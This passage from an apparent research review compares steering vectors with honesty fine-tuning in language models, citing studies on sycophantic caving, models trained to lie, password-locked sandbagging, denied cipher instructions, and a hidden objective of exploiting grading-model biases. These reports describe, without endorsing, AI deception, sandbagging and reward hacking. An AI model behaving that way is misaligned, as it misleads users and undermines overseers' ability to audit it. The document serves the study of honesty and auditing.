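The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85 percent on logical claims to 100 percent on a test about concealed insider trading, and the next few were also accurate across domains. The directions from step 4 were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. In a separate experiment, the researchers erased the information that predicts one kind of truth, retrained the probes, and found directions shared by only some domains. When they fitted a model to these patterns, it gave the most weight to directions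 shared by three to six domains.

An honesty vector from any one dataset is therefore probably a blend of general, partly shared and specific directions, in proportions that depend on the examples. Herbster and colleagues' 50 workplace mistakes would give a different blend from a set of trivia questions. A fine-tuned model could match the general part of such a vector or only the part about workplace mistakes, and a single similarity score would not show which.

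The usual similarity score has a problem of its own. The cosine between probe directions was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. A probe trained on definitional claims scored 0.99 on empirical ones, for example. Ying and colleagues blame the thousands of dimensions in which activations barely vary. Their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and the rest add noise to the angle. They corrected for this with a weighted cosine, where Σ is the covariance of the test activations:

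cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

Suppose activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because most of the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first axis, where they agree. Across pairs of real datasets, the weighted cosine predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). Weighting by variance suits probes because they only score activations that already occur. A steering vector can push activations to values that rarely occur, which may strongly affect later layers, so low-variance dimensions can't be ignored when comparing steering vectors.

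Training can also change the direction used for comparison. In the pretrained versions of two Llama models, probes trained on ordinary claims scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the score fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Ordinary post-training had moved sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood, and honesty fine-tuning might cause a similar shift or reverse this one. A researcher who extracts a direction from the original model should check that it still works in the fine-tuned one.

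### Steering along them

Ying and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what a model says, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Then they added one direction at a time to the MLP output at layer 15.

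Steering along the domain-specific directions widened the gap in favor of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, multiplying its odds by about 1.05. Steering along the general direction narrowed the gap by 0.07, multiplying the odds by about 0.93. It made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. Effects were largest where the model already strongly favored the correct answer (+0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one) and minimal where it favored the wrong one.

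These effects are small and concern accuracy more than honesty. Nobody was pressing the model to lie about SimpleQA questions, so a direction that partly represents resistance to flattery had little effect, as Ying and colleagues suggest. They also propose a deeper explanation, that the general probe is a sum of specific directions and only the specific ones influence the output. A general direction would then be much more useful for monitoring a model than for changing it. Deciding between the two explanations would require steering along the general direction in situations where the model does lie.

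However, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, found that steering along probe directions reliably changed behavior, and that probes trained on diverse data yielded truth directions consistent across domains. Their results were most encouraging for individual attention heads. This fits with the clearest case of two honesty-related directions that have different functions, which was also found in attention heads.

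### Telling the truth and standing by it

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model answers a TruthfulQA question correctly and the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7 percent of its correct answers, and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 51.7 percent. The researchers trained separate probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and each attention head to distinguish dialogues in which the model caved from those in which it held firm. They then steered the model away from caving along each probe's direction.

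| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B: correct answers abandoned (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: correct answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe direction in MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

In Gemma's residual stream, the best probe was 99.6 percent accurate, yet steering along residual-stream probe directions did not change how often the model caved. In Llama, steering the attention heads along probe directions did no better than steering them in a random direction. The probe may have learned to detect the wording that accompanies caving, since many of the dialogues in which the model caved open with an apology. But the model can also apologize without caving. On a question about dinosaurs,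 Gemma with steered attention heads still apologized to the user and then repeated its correct answer.

Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a truthful direction built using Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention method. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made both its first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it caved. Steering along the sycophancy direction substantially reduced caving and had little effect on accuracy. The cosine between the two directions, averaged over attention heads, was −0.22, with a spread of 0.12, and they shared about a third of their 32 most informative heads.

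The sycophancy probe's direction points toward caving, so its cosine of −0.22 with the truthful direction means that the opposite direction, toward holding firm, has a cosine of +0.22. The directions for the two desirable behaviors, truthfulness and holding firm, are therefore slightly aligned, although Genadi and colleagues describe the relation as a mild anti-correlation. The overlap is small, but ordinary cosines predicted transfer badly for Ying and colleagues, so the difference in behavior is better evidence that these directions are distinct.

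It is less clear how far the sycophancy direction itself generalizes. On two other question sets, it reduced Gemma's caving from 52.0 to 44.4 percent (MMLU) and from 52.4 to 51.5 percent (ARC). It reduced Llama's from 63.9 to 58.8 percent on MMLU, where a plain instruction did slightly better (58.3 percent), and from 53.4 to 46.7 percent on ARC.

Honesty fine-tuning might make a model both more truthful and more likely to stand by its answers. A comparison with the truthful direction alone would make the second improvement look like a departure from honesty.

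### Why a good probe can be a weak steering vector

The residual-stream result, like Li and colleagues' result in LLaMA-7B, shows that the direction that best predicts honesty need not be the one that causes it. A probe separates two groups of activations, so it gives little weight to any dimension in which both groups vary widely, even if their averages differ most there. That dimension may still be the important one for steering.

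Suppose honest activations exceed dishonest ones by (2, 1) on average, and the variance within each group is 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Under standard assumptions, the best linear classifier divides the average difference on each axis by the variance along that axis, which gives the direction (0.125, 1). The averages are 1.1 standard deviations apart along this direction and 0.6 apart along (2, 1), so the classifier's direction detects honesty much better. But its cosine with (2, 1) is only 0.55. If the model's behavior responds only to movement along (2, 1), a push in the classifier's direction has 55 percent of the effect of an equally long push along (2, 1).

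Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a continuous family of directions between the two extremes,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, Σ_W is the covariance within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w_λ becomes the plain difference of means. As λ shrinks, the direction adjusts more and more for the spread within each group.

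They tested 13 values of λ, plus the difference of means itself, on TruthfulQA. They measured steering by the change in the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the best false one. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

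In all three models, the best detector was a poor steering vector. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.97, but it moved the answer margin only 21 percent as far as the difference of means did in Llama, 25 percent in Qwen and 64 percent in Gemma. Much of this gap arose because the cosine between the two directions was well below one half, and holding the side effect fixed allowed only a slightly stronger push to compensate. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for both truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best direction for steering was either the difference of means or closer to it than the best direction for probing was.

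The advice to use the difference of means has exceptions. Removing an instruction from the steering prompt, so that it matched the text used for probing, cut the effect of Gemma's difference of means by about two-thirds, and the best detector then steered 30 percent more strongly. The gap between the two methods also varies across behaviors related to honesty. In a test that steered models toward admitting ignorance on obscure factual questions, the detector produced about as many extra admissions as the difference of means in Qwen and Gemma, but fewer in Llama. The truthfulness experiment used TruthfulQA both to make the vectors and to test them, so it doesn't show whether either kind works on other data.

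Ying and colleagues found both their general truth direction and their specific directions by training classifiers, so comparing the two kinds is fair. But a general direction built from differences of means might steer better than the one they tried.

### Removing truth directions barely changes a persona's answers

Removing a direction tests whether the model was relying on it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, they called between 41 and 89 percent of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6 percent without it. Truth probe scores, which are computed from the models' internal activations, also shifted toward true for these beliefs. This shift alone doesn't show that the persona changes the answer by changing the truth signal.

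When Ghosh removed the truth directions, however, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0 to 13 percent. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the effect. Most of the effect must have come through some other mechanism. Results were similar for full-sentence answers and for LoRA.

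Ghosh is confident of the effect but less confident of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Using Stratified INLP, Ying and colleagues removed one accurate truth direction after another and still found more, so removing the directions a probe has found may leave usable information about truth behind. Ghosh's result is therefore stronger evidence against the particular directions removed than against truth signals in general.

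A related experiment suggests that fine-tuning can change what a model says while barely changing what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas. They scaled probe readings so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The model took on the personas almost perfectly, but readings for false beliefs that were accepted in the persona's day rose by only 0.05. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly malicious (emergent misalignment) raised readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction, whose cosine similarity with the original was then about 0.58.

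Honesty fine-tuning should resemble the persona training in this respect. If it works as intended, it changes whether the model reports what it represents as true, but not the representation itself. The truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones, is then the wrong comparison for its main effect. A contrastive direction that separates honest from dishonest reports of the same facts would be a closer match. Researchers can still use the truth direction to check whether training has also changed how the model represents the facts.

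A direction learned from prompted lies may not represent the dishonesty that fine-tuning removes from models trained to deceive. At the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models that had been told to lie, and found that detection improved with model capability. They then built 13 models trained to lie, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did far worse on these models. Researchers often test honesty fine-tuning on models trained to deceive, such as the one in Anthropic's study that follows a coded instruction and denies it.

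*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that vectors for traits such as assertiveness also differ when researchers extract them under different personas, and that how well they steer and detect those traits varies accordingly. Many honesty tests assign the model a role, so a vector from its default assistant persona may be a poor match for those tests.

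### One vector, four behaviors

Even a perfect match in direction might not show that two vectors have the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a language model toward a different task at each of four strengths. One of those tasks is writing negative-sounding responses. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated third one.

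Nonlinear layers make this possible. Imagine that later neurons combine to compute

max(0, α − 1) − 2·max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3),

where α is the strength of the push. The result is 0 up to α = 1, climbs to 1 at α = 2, and is back to 0 from α = 3 onward. Other neurons with thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 would respond only when α is near 5. If the two groups drive different behaviors, one direction controls both, and only the length of the push decides which behavior appears.

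So two shifts in the same direction don't necessarily share a mechanism. A fine-tuning shift exactly parallel to an honesty vector but three times as long could in principle have an unrelated effect. This problem is most serious for version 2 of the single-direction claim, which allows the strength to vary from prompt to prompt. The second experiment raises a similar problem for combining directions. Adding a vector for truthful answers to one for standing by them might not produce both behaviors, so the sum needs its own test.

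One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. An optimizer searching thousands of dimensions can find a vector with almost any odd property, and this one was set up to find vectors whose meaning changes with strength. A contrastive direction comes from the model's own activations on ordinary text, and nobody selected it for that property. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that averages of activations in a high-dimensional space are also strange objects, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. The claim that contrastive vectors are more natural needs a definition of "natural" precise enough to exclude the counterexamples.

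The reply seems right about how likely the problem is. Hewitt shows that such vectors exist, but not that a typical honesty vector is one of them, and concedes that models may use some directions in a truly linear way. There is also evidence that ordinary steering vectors can behave in an orderly way. Xu and colleagues found a roughly linear response at small strengths, and Genadi and colleagues' attention-head directions changed caving fairly consistently as the strength varied. But Genadi and colleagues' residual-stream and MLP directions did not, even though they also came from the model's own activations, so deriving a vector contrastively does not guarantee orderly behavior.

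The reply also applies only to the honesty vector, which is built from averages of the model's own activations. Fine-tuning and the search for a fitted vector that imitates a fine-tuned model both use gradient descent instead. There is no particular reason to expect either to produce the strange vectors that Hewitt deliberately sought, but the reply does not rule them out. A researcher can address much of the worry by steering with the honesty vector at a range of strengths that includes the length of the fine-tuning shift. If honesty rises steadily over that range and no unrelated behavior appears, a fine-tuning shift parallel to the honesty vector is reasonable evidence of a similar effect.

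### Which yardsticks remain usable

Researchers can still compare fine-tuning with extracted vectors if they use several and confirm what each one does. They might need one direction for standing by a correct answer, another for admitting to hidden instructions and a third for refusing to state a falsehood that the model's assigned role calls for. Each should come from examples of that behavior in a similar role, with the difference of means as the starting point. If two directions turn out to have the same effects, researchers can merge them.

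A candidate direction qualifies if adding it makes the model under study more honest than adding a random vector with the same side effect on neutral text, and removing it makes the model less honest. Góral and colleagues' vector for Qwen-2.5-7B would fail the first test because it lowered that model's honesty on MASK, so a wide angle between it and a fine-tuning shift would be uninformative. A probe's accuracy can't replace these tests, as the 99.6 percent accurate probe in Gemma shows.

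Researchers can extract a direction from a model's admissions and denials of hidden instructions and measure its angle to the fine-tuning shift, even if the model was trained or tested on the same behavior. To measure what share of the fine-tuning gain steering recovers on a held-out task, they still need a vector made from other data.

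## Experiments that compare steering with honesty fine-tuning on held-out tasks

Two studies have compared honesty steering with ordinary honesty fine-tuning on held-out tasks. In Anthropic's study of Claude models, fine-tuning did better on average. In a study of two Qwen3 models, steering did better than fine-tuning on the larger model and much worse on the smaller one. Two more studies report large gains from steering on the MASK benchmark, but one compares it with fine-tuning that targets the steering vector itself, and the other doesn't compare it with any honesty-trained model.

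### Five kinds of dishonest Claude

In the Anthropic study of November 2025, Wang and colleagues chose models that lie about different things and for different reasons.

| Setting | Model | The lie |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released | Picks the wrong answer when the user hints at a harmful purpose |
| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released | States a falsehood that suits its assigned role, such as campaign staffer |
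| Secret constraint | Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | Follows an instruction written in cipher and denies knowing of it |
| Password lock | Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | Solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password |
| Hidden objective | Claude Haiku 3.5 with extra training | Denies that it tries to please the models that grade AI answers during training |

The model with the hidden objective was trained on invented documents about 52 biases in those grading models, and learned to exploit 47 of them. One is a bias toward recipes with chocolate, so the model adds chocolate where it doesn't belong.

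For MASK, the secret constraint and the hidden objective, another Claude model read the relevant facts and judged whether each answer was honest. For harm pressure and the password lock, Wang and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the pressure to answer badly. They kept questions that the original model answered correctly at least 75 percent of the time without the pressure. The altered model counted as honest on a question if its accuracy under pressure came within 20 percentage points of that level. A model that guessed on a two-option question would usually fail this test, so an intervention that only made the answers random would improve the score little.

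The researchers picked harm-pressure questions that Sonnet 3.7 had answered wrongly under pressure, so its honesty score on them starts at zero. The 27 percent average for the original models partly reflects this selection, so the gains in honesty are more informative than the absolute scores.

The fine-tuning data were half confessions about deceptive instructions and half confessions of lies just told. They drew on about 10,000 system prompts that induce deception. Sonnet 3.7 itself wrote the honest answers when given an added instruction to be truthful. Confessions about instructions, used alone, worked best for honesty, while confessions of earlier lies worked best for detecting lies. Adding an honesty prompt to the fine-tuned model raised average honesty from 52 to 65 percent.

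Fine-tuning had made three of the five models dishonest, so any further training might have undone this. To check, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned on code, instruction-following data and ordinary web text. Honesty data clearly had a greater effect than these controls.

They built their steering vector from one confession and one denial, both under a deceptive system prompt from the same data, and tried strengths between 1 and 2. They had also tried simpler pairs on the test settings and kept the pair that worked best, which probably favored steering slightly. Steering still raised average honesty less than fine-tuning did. Herbster and colleagues estimate that steering cut the rate of dishonest answers on MASK by about 15 percent.

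Random noise serves as a control for steering, roughly as unrelated data does for fine-tuning, because it disturbs the model without targeting honesty. When Wang and colleagues added noise to a middle layer, honesty did not generally rise, but it rose a great deal in the password-locked model. That model's bad answers seem easy to disrupt, so a steering gain there is weak evidence for an honesty direction.

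#### The steered model as a lie detector

The methods differed most when Wang and colleagues used the altered models to detect lies. Each model scored transcripts from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to contain a false statement. The original models reached an average AUROC of 0.82. Honesty fine-tuning combined with an honesty prompt raised this to 0.88, while steering lowered it to 0.54, barely above chance.

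AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks transcripts, so adding the same amount to every score would have left it unchanged. The vector must have disturbed the ranking, perhaps by pushing most scores to the same extreme. This is hard to reconcile with the vector doing a weaker version of what fine-tuning does. However, the vector came from a "yes" and a "no" answer to an accusation, so it may push the model to agree with accusations of any kind. A vector from other examples might not have this effect.

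#### Other clues in the Claude experiments

Wang and colleagues also trained models to be honest only when a marker in the prompt switches on a special mode. The models became more honest in the default mode too, and they still lied sometimes in the special mode. A constant shift would also make the default mode more honest, but so would many other changes.

Another finding suggests that different lies involve different signals. A lie detector built from Claude Haiku 3.5's internal feature for "correct multiple-choice answer" was perfectly accurate on harm pressure, but that feature has no obvious use for detecting denials of a hidden goal. If fine-tuning works through several specialized signals like this one, a single vector will miss some of them.

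The original models could often produce honest answers. When they were given the best honesty prompt and sampled four times, the chance that at least one answer was honest exceeded the fine-tuned model's honesty rate for a single answer in every setting except the secret constraint. Almost any small intervention might therefore make many of these answers honest, so a gain from steering is weaker evidence that steering and fine-tuning share a mechanism.

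It is also unclear whether the models in the three trained settings are lying at all. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models trained to lie. For most families, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs their lies supposedly contradicted. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may say it automatically.

Wang and colleagues looked for hidden beliefs in the password-locked model. When they quoted its solutions back to it without the password, it detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.87. When they had it write the user's next message, the simulated user called 77 percent of wrong solutions wrong, but also 40 percent of correct ones. The model probably recognizes many of its errors. When it misses one, a better answer after steering or fine-tuning is a gain in accuracy from recovered skill.

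### Censored Qwen models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies censorship in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking instead of artificial lies. The Chinese developer of these open-weight models trained them to censor political topics. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, the models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods. They sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

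Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 censored topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 for tuning and 90 for testing. To grade the answers, they collected over 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had Gemini 3 Flash check them. Gemini also marked whether each answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact, and rated the whole answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, which they call an honesty score. The score measures honesty only to the extent that the tested models have learned the facts. However, neither the fine-tuning data nor the steering data concerned the censored topics, so a higher score can't come from newly learned facts.

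They tested two steering vectors:

- **A confession vector.** Following Anthropic's recipe, they used one deceptive system prompt (for an adviser who plays down parents' worries about their children) with a confession and a denial.
- **A factual-instruction vector.** They took 306 pairs in which the model makes the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, after an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate. The vector was the difference between the two average activations.

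Casademunt and colleagues tried each of the two steering vectors at two layers, 50 and 75 percent of the way through the model, and at strengths of 1 and 2. They kept to these strengths because stronger steering degraded the text. Both vectors improved the honesty score on the tuning questions by similar amounts. They used the factual-instruction vector for the main test because it also reduced the number of lies.

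Fine-tuning used rank-32 LoRA adapters on the attention and MLP matrices, with up to 5,000 examples. In the dataset that worked best, the model gives an honest or a deceptive answer, the user asks whether it was fully honest and unbiased, and the model learns to reply truthfully. The table gives the results on the 90 test questions.

| Model and measure | Original | Steered | Fine-tuned | Share of gain recovered |
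|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, honesty score | 42.8 | 59.5 | 52.0 | 182% |
| Qwen3-32B, facts recovered over ten answers (%) | 68.8 | 84.9 | 77.3 | 189% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty score | 17.2 | 25.9 | 40.2 | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, facts recovered over ten answers (%) | 26.5 | 39.5 | 73.2 | 28% |

A fact counts as recovered if the ten answers mention it correctly more often than they contradict it.

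On the smaller model, fine-tuning clearly beat steering, recovering 34 points more of the facts with standard errors of only about 3 points. This vector, at this layer and strength, did not reproduce most of what fine-tuning changed in that model. On the larger model, steering led by 7.6 points, but that lead is less certain because the standard errors are 2.4 and 3.3. The shares there are also high largely because fine-tuning barely helped, which made the denominator small. A system prompt asking for complete honesty scored 52.3, the same as fine-tuning within the margin of error.

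If steering makes the same change as fine-tuning, only more weakly, it should correct contradictions and fill in omissions in the same proportions. It did so in the smaller model. Fine-tuning's 46.7-point gain came about equally from facts the original model had contradicted (23.6 points) and facts it had never mentioned (23.2), as did steering's 13.0-point gain (6.8 and 6.3). This only weakly supports a shared mechanism. The original model contradicted 43.8 percent of the facts and omitted 29.8 percent, so a method that repaired failures at random would produce a fairly similar split.

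Honesty training also changed how readily the models confessed. Casademunt and colleagues took answers from the original models and, in a follow-up question, asked the original and fine-tuned versions whether their last response had been inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B confessed after 78 percent of untruthful answers before training and 77 percent afterward, but its rate of false confessions, those given after truthful answers, rose from 27 to 55 percent. In the smaller model, correct confessions rose from 21 to 76 percent and false ones stayed near 50. The same training data apparently made the larger model confess more freely and the smaller one recognize or admit more of its falsehoods. A vector that captured only "admit fault when asked" could reproduce the larger model's change without making it any more honest.

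### Training on data that has nothing to do with honesty

Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the Qwen models more truthful. Casademunt and colleagues had included this data, a standard set of instructions and answers called Alpaca, as a control. They suggest that fine-tuning might undo the censorship training, or that instruction-following data might itself encourage honesty.

In a second control, DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model, rewrote the answers to the same Alpaca questions, and the benefit disappeared. If further training had simply made the models forget their censorship, training on the rewritten answers should have helped too. The benefit probably came from something in the original answers, perhaps values or habits of the Western model that wrote them. Neither explanation accounts well for the gain from the chosen honesty data, because Qwen3-32B wrote those answers.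 That gain is more likely to come from the honest content, although the controls used only the ten tuning questions.

Comparisons with steering should include controls like these. Suppose honesty fine-tuning raises a score by 20 points, fine-tuning on unrelated data raises it by 8, steering raises it by 12, and random noise has no effect. Steering recovers 60 percent of the total gain, but its 12 points equal the entire gain that depends on honest content (20 minus 8). The claim that honesty training acts along a single direction is mainly about that part of the gain. Subtracting the control's gain assumes that the two effects add up, which they may not, so comparing the steered model directly with both fine-tuned models would be better.

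### Large steering gains on MASK

MASK has more than 1,500 hand-written examples in six categories. A model may face pressure to deny a well-known fact, deny a fact supplied in its instructions, stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. Wang and colleagues used only the categories on well-known and supplied facts, while Herbster and colleagues pooled all six and Góral and colleagues averaged over the whole benchmark. The studies also used different judges, so gains within one study are more meaningful than differences between studies.

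Herbster and colleagues' paper, first posted in April 2026, has the largest gains. They applied the honesty direction from their workplace scenarios in three ways. All three raised the MASK honesty of both models:

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | Qwen3.6-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6 | 63.2 |
| Constant push on every token | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| Move dishonest-looking tokens to a fixed target | 81.2 | 78.4 |
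| Reflect dishonest-looking tokens across the threshold | 75.5 | 76.0 |

The researchers chose the steering layer and strength using their own workplace scenarios, so the content of MASK was held out. Its format was less fully held out, because both the scenarios and many MASK prompts use a system prompt to assign a role and encourage deception. On Llama, steering at a constant strength achieved 85 percent of the best method's gain, so most of the improvement did not require varying the strength from token to token.

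There is no honesty-trained Llama for comparison, so these figures don't give the share of the fine-tuning gain that steering recovers. They do show how high a fine-tuned model would have to score before steering fell clearly short. If honesty fine-tuning raised the same model to 80 percent, the constant steering vector would have recovered 89 percent of that gain.

Steering also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The original model scored 82.2 percent. The constant push lowered this by about 13 points, the reflection method by only about 3, and the fixed-target method, which had the highest MASK score, by about 16. It would be fairer to compare steering and fine-tuning at settings with similar side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did when comparing steering vectors.

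#### Steering models that training had made dishonest

Herbster and colleagues also applied the same vector to fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Training on risky financial advice had made one version broadly misaligned and lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Steering raised it to 79.4 percent with the fixed-target method and 74.6 percent with the reflection method. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but the vector could still work if the direction had rotated somewhat. Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine of 0.58 for the truth direction after similar training, and even at that value, steering with the original vector would keep more than half of its effect along the new direction.

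AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to hide a behavior and deny it, has been used to compare steering vectors. An AI investigator questions each model and tries to identify the behavior. It succeeded in 42 to 44 percent of cases without steering, 35 to 39 percent with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool, and 83 to 91 percent with Herbster and colleagues' vector and selective methods. Someone who tested only the original tool would have concluded that honesty steering doesn't help identify the hidden behaviors.

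The same vector also worked in *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors must deceive their crewmates to win. Steering the impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49 percent to 95 percent with the fixed-target method and to 80 percent with the reflection method. Herbster and colleagues argue that the change comes from honesty because these methods preserve capability. Their argument is stronger for the reflection method, since the fixed-target method lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points and may have made the impostors worse at the game.

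### Why steering was weaker on Claude

Herbster and colleagues estimate that they cut dishonesty on MASK by 60 percent, compared with 15 percent in Anthropic's study. They attribute much of the difference to better contrastive data and a better choice of layer. The choice of MASK categories can't explain the difference, because Anthropic used well-known and supplied facts, the two categories where Herbster and colleagues saw the largest gains.

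The AuditBench comparison supports their explanation, because both steering tools worked on the same models. However, Herbster and colleagues changed both the vector and the method of applying it, so the result does not isolate the effect of the data. In the Qwen3 experiments, 306 pairs gave about the same honesty gain as one, so adding more pairs is not enough. The kind of example may matter more. Herbster and colleagues used the model's own honest and deceptive answers, which differ throughout, whereas the two answers in each of the 306 pairs are identical and only the preceding instruction differs.

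Their layer sweep also supports the explanation. Steering worked best around layer 26 of 80 in Llama and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. Anthropic used the middle layer, which would be right for that Qwen model but well past the peak for Llama. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it is right for Claude.

The choice of tokens to steer matters even more. Under a malicious system prompt, Llama scored 24 out of 100 for honesty on the workplace scenarios. Constant steering raised this to 75 when applied to every token, including the prompt, but only to 38 when applied to generated tokens alone. Qwen3.6-27B's score rose from 31 to 80 with every token steered, and to 45 with only generated tokens steered. Casademunt and colleagues steered only generated tokens, so their result on the smaller Qwen3 model may understate the effect the vector could have. A fine-tuned model uses its changed weights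 on the prompt as well as the answer, so steering every token is the closer comparison.

Models may also differ in how uniformly they represent honesty. Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B using pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and it detected deceptive role-play with an AUROC of 0.96. Similar probes reached 0.79 on Qwen3-32B and 0.82 on the smaller Qwen3 model. On Claude Haiku 3.5, Wang and colleagues got 0.70 with a setup close to the Llama one, and at best 0.82 when they used only the last token. Llama-3.3-70B therefore had both the largest MASK gain and the honesty probe that transferred best. Its results may be unusually favorable to the single-direction claim, though this is only weak evidence because probe accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well steering works.

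### When fine-tuning aims at the steering vector

Góral and colleagues' study of December 2025 is the one case on MASK where steering beat a fine-tuned model directly. Their method steers many layers at once. It extracts a separate honesty direction at each layer ℓ and adds it with strength

α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²),

a bell curve centered on layer μ with width σ. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, for example, the strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layer 20 and 0.14 at layer 24.

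This raised honesty from 20.8 to 38.0 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0 to 33.9 percent on Qwen-2.5-7B. It also outperformed spreading the same total strength evenly, randomly or over a block of layers. On both models it beat a LoRA adapter trained with a version of LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation), Zou and colleagues' method that uses a steering vector as its training target.

LoRRA runs the original model on a text, adds the vector v to the activation h at chosen layers, and trains the adapter so that the adapted model's activation h′ comes close to the result. In its simplest form, it minimizes the average of

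‖h′ − (h + αv)‖².

If training succeeds perfectly, the fine-tuning shift h′ − h equals the steering vector αv, because the loss function requires it. Góral and colleagues gave the adapter the same honest and dishonest targets they used to build their vectors. Their experiment therefore tests how well an adapter can imitate honesty steering, and can't show whether training a model on confessions would shift its activations the same way.

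The adapter was trained to copy the steering vector, which also limits what steering's better results show. A perfect copy would have matched the vector's results. Steering could have done better because the adapter copied the vector imperfectly, or because the bell curve distributed the push better than the adapter did. The researchers also tuned the curve on a quarter of MASK.

Even taken at face value, the result does not favor a single vector at one layer. On Qwen-2.5-7B, steering many layers beat LoRRA, but the best single-layer intervention made the model less honest than no steering. At least for that model, multi-layer steering needed either several vectors or a vector at a layer that the single-layer search had not identified.

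### How fair the comparisons are

These comparisons usually use less data for steering than for fine-tuning. Anthropic compared steering with one contrastive pair to fine-tuning on thousands of confessions. This puts steering at a serious disadvantage in a test of which method makes models more honest, because a vector built from one pair also reflects the quirks of that pair's wording. On Qwen3, vectors built from 1 and 306 pairs gave similar results, which suggests that averaging out those quirks does not always help much, but the two sets also contained different kinds of example. A better controlled test would build vectors from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 of the same confessions used for fine-tuning.

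Fine-tuning can also act at every layer, while most of the vectors act at only one. Testing the single-direction claim requires this restriction, though an engineer choosing between the methods might consider it unfair and steer more layers. If one vector at a well-chosen layer matches an adapter that could have changed every layer, the adapter's extra freedom was mostly unnecessary. A failure to match the adapter is weaker evidence against the claim, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or vector.

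Steering and fine-tuning received different amounts of tuning, but the differences don't all favor one method. Casademunt and colleagues tried four combinations of layer and strength for each steering vector. For fine-tuning, they tried nine honesty datasets, then several learning rates and numbers of epochs. They made all these choices using ten questions, so luck probably influenced which versions reached the final test. Herbster and colleagues searched all 80 of Llama's layers and several strengths.

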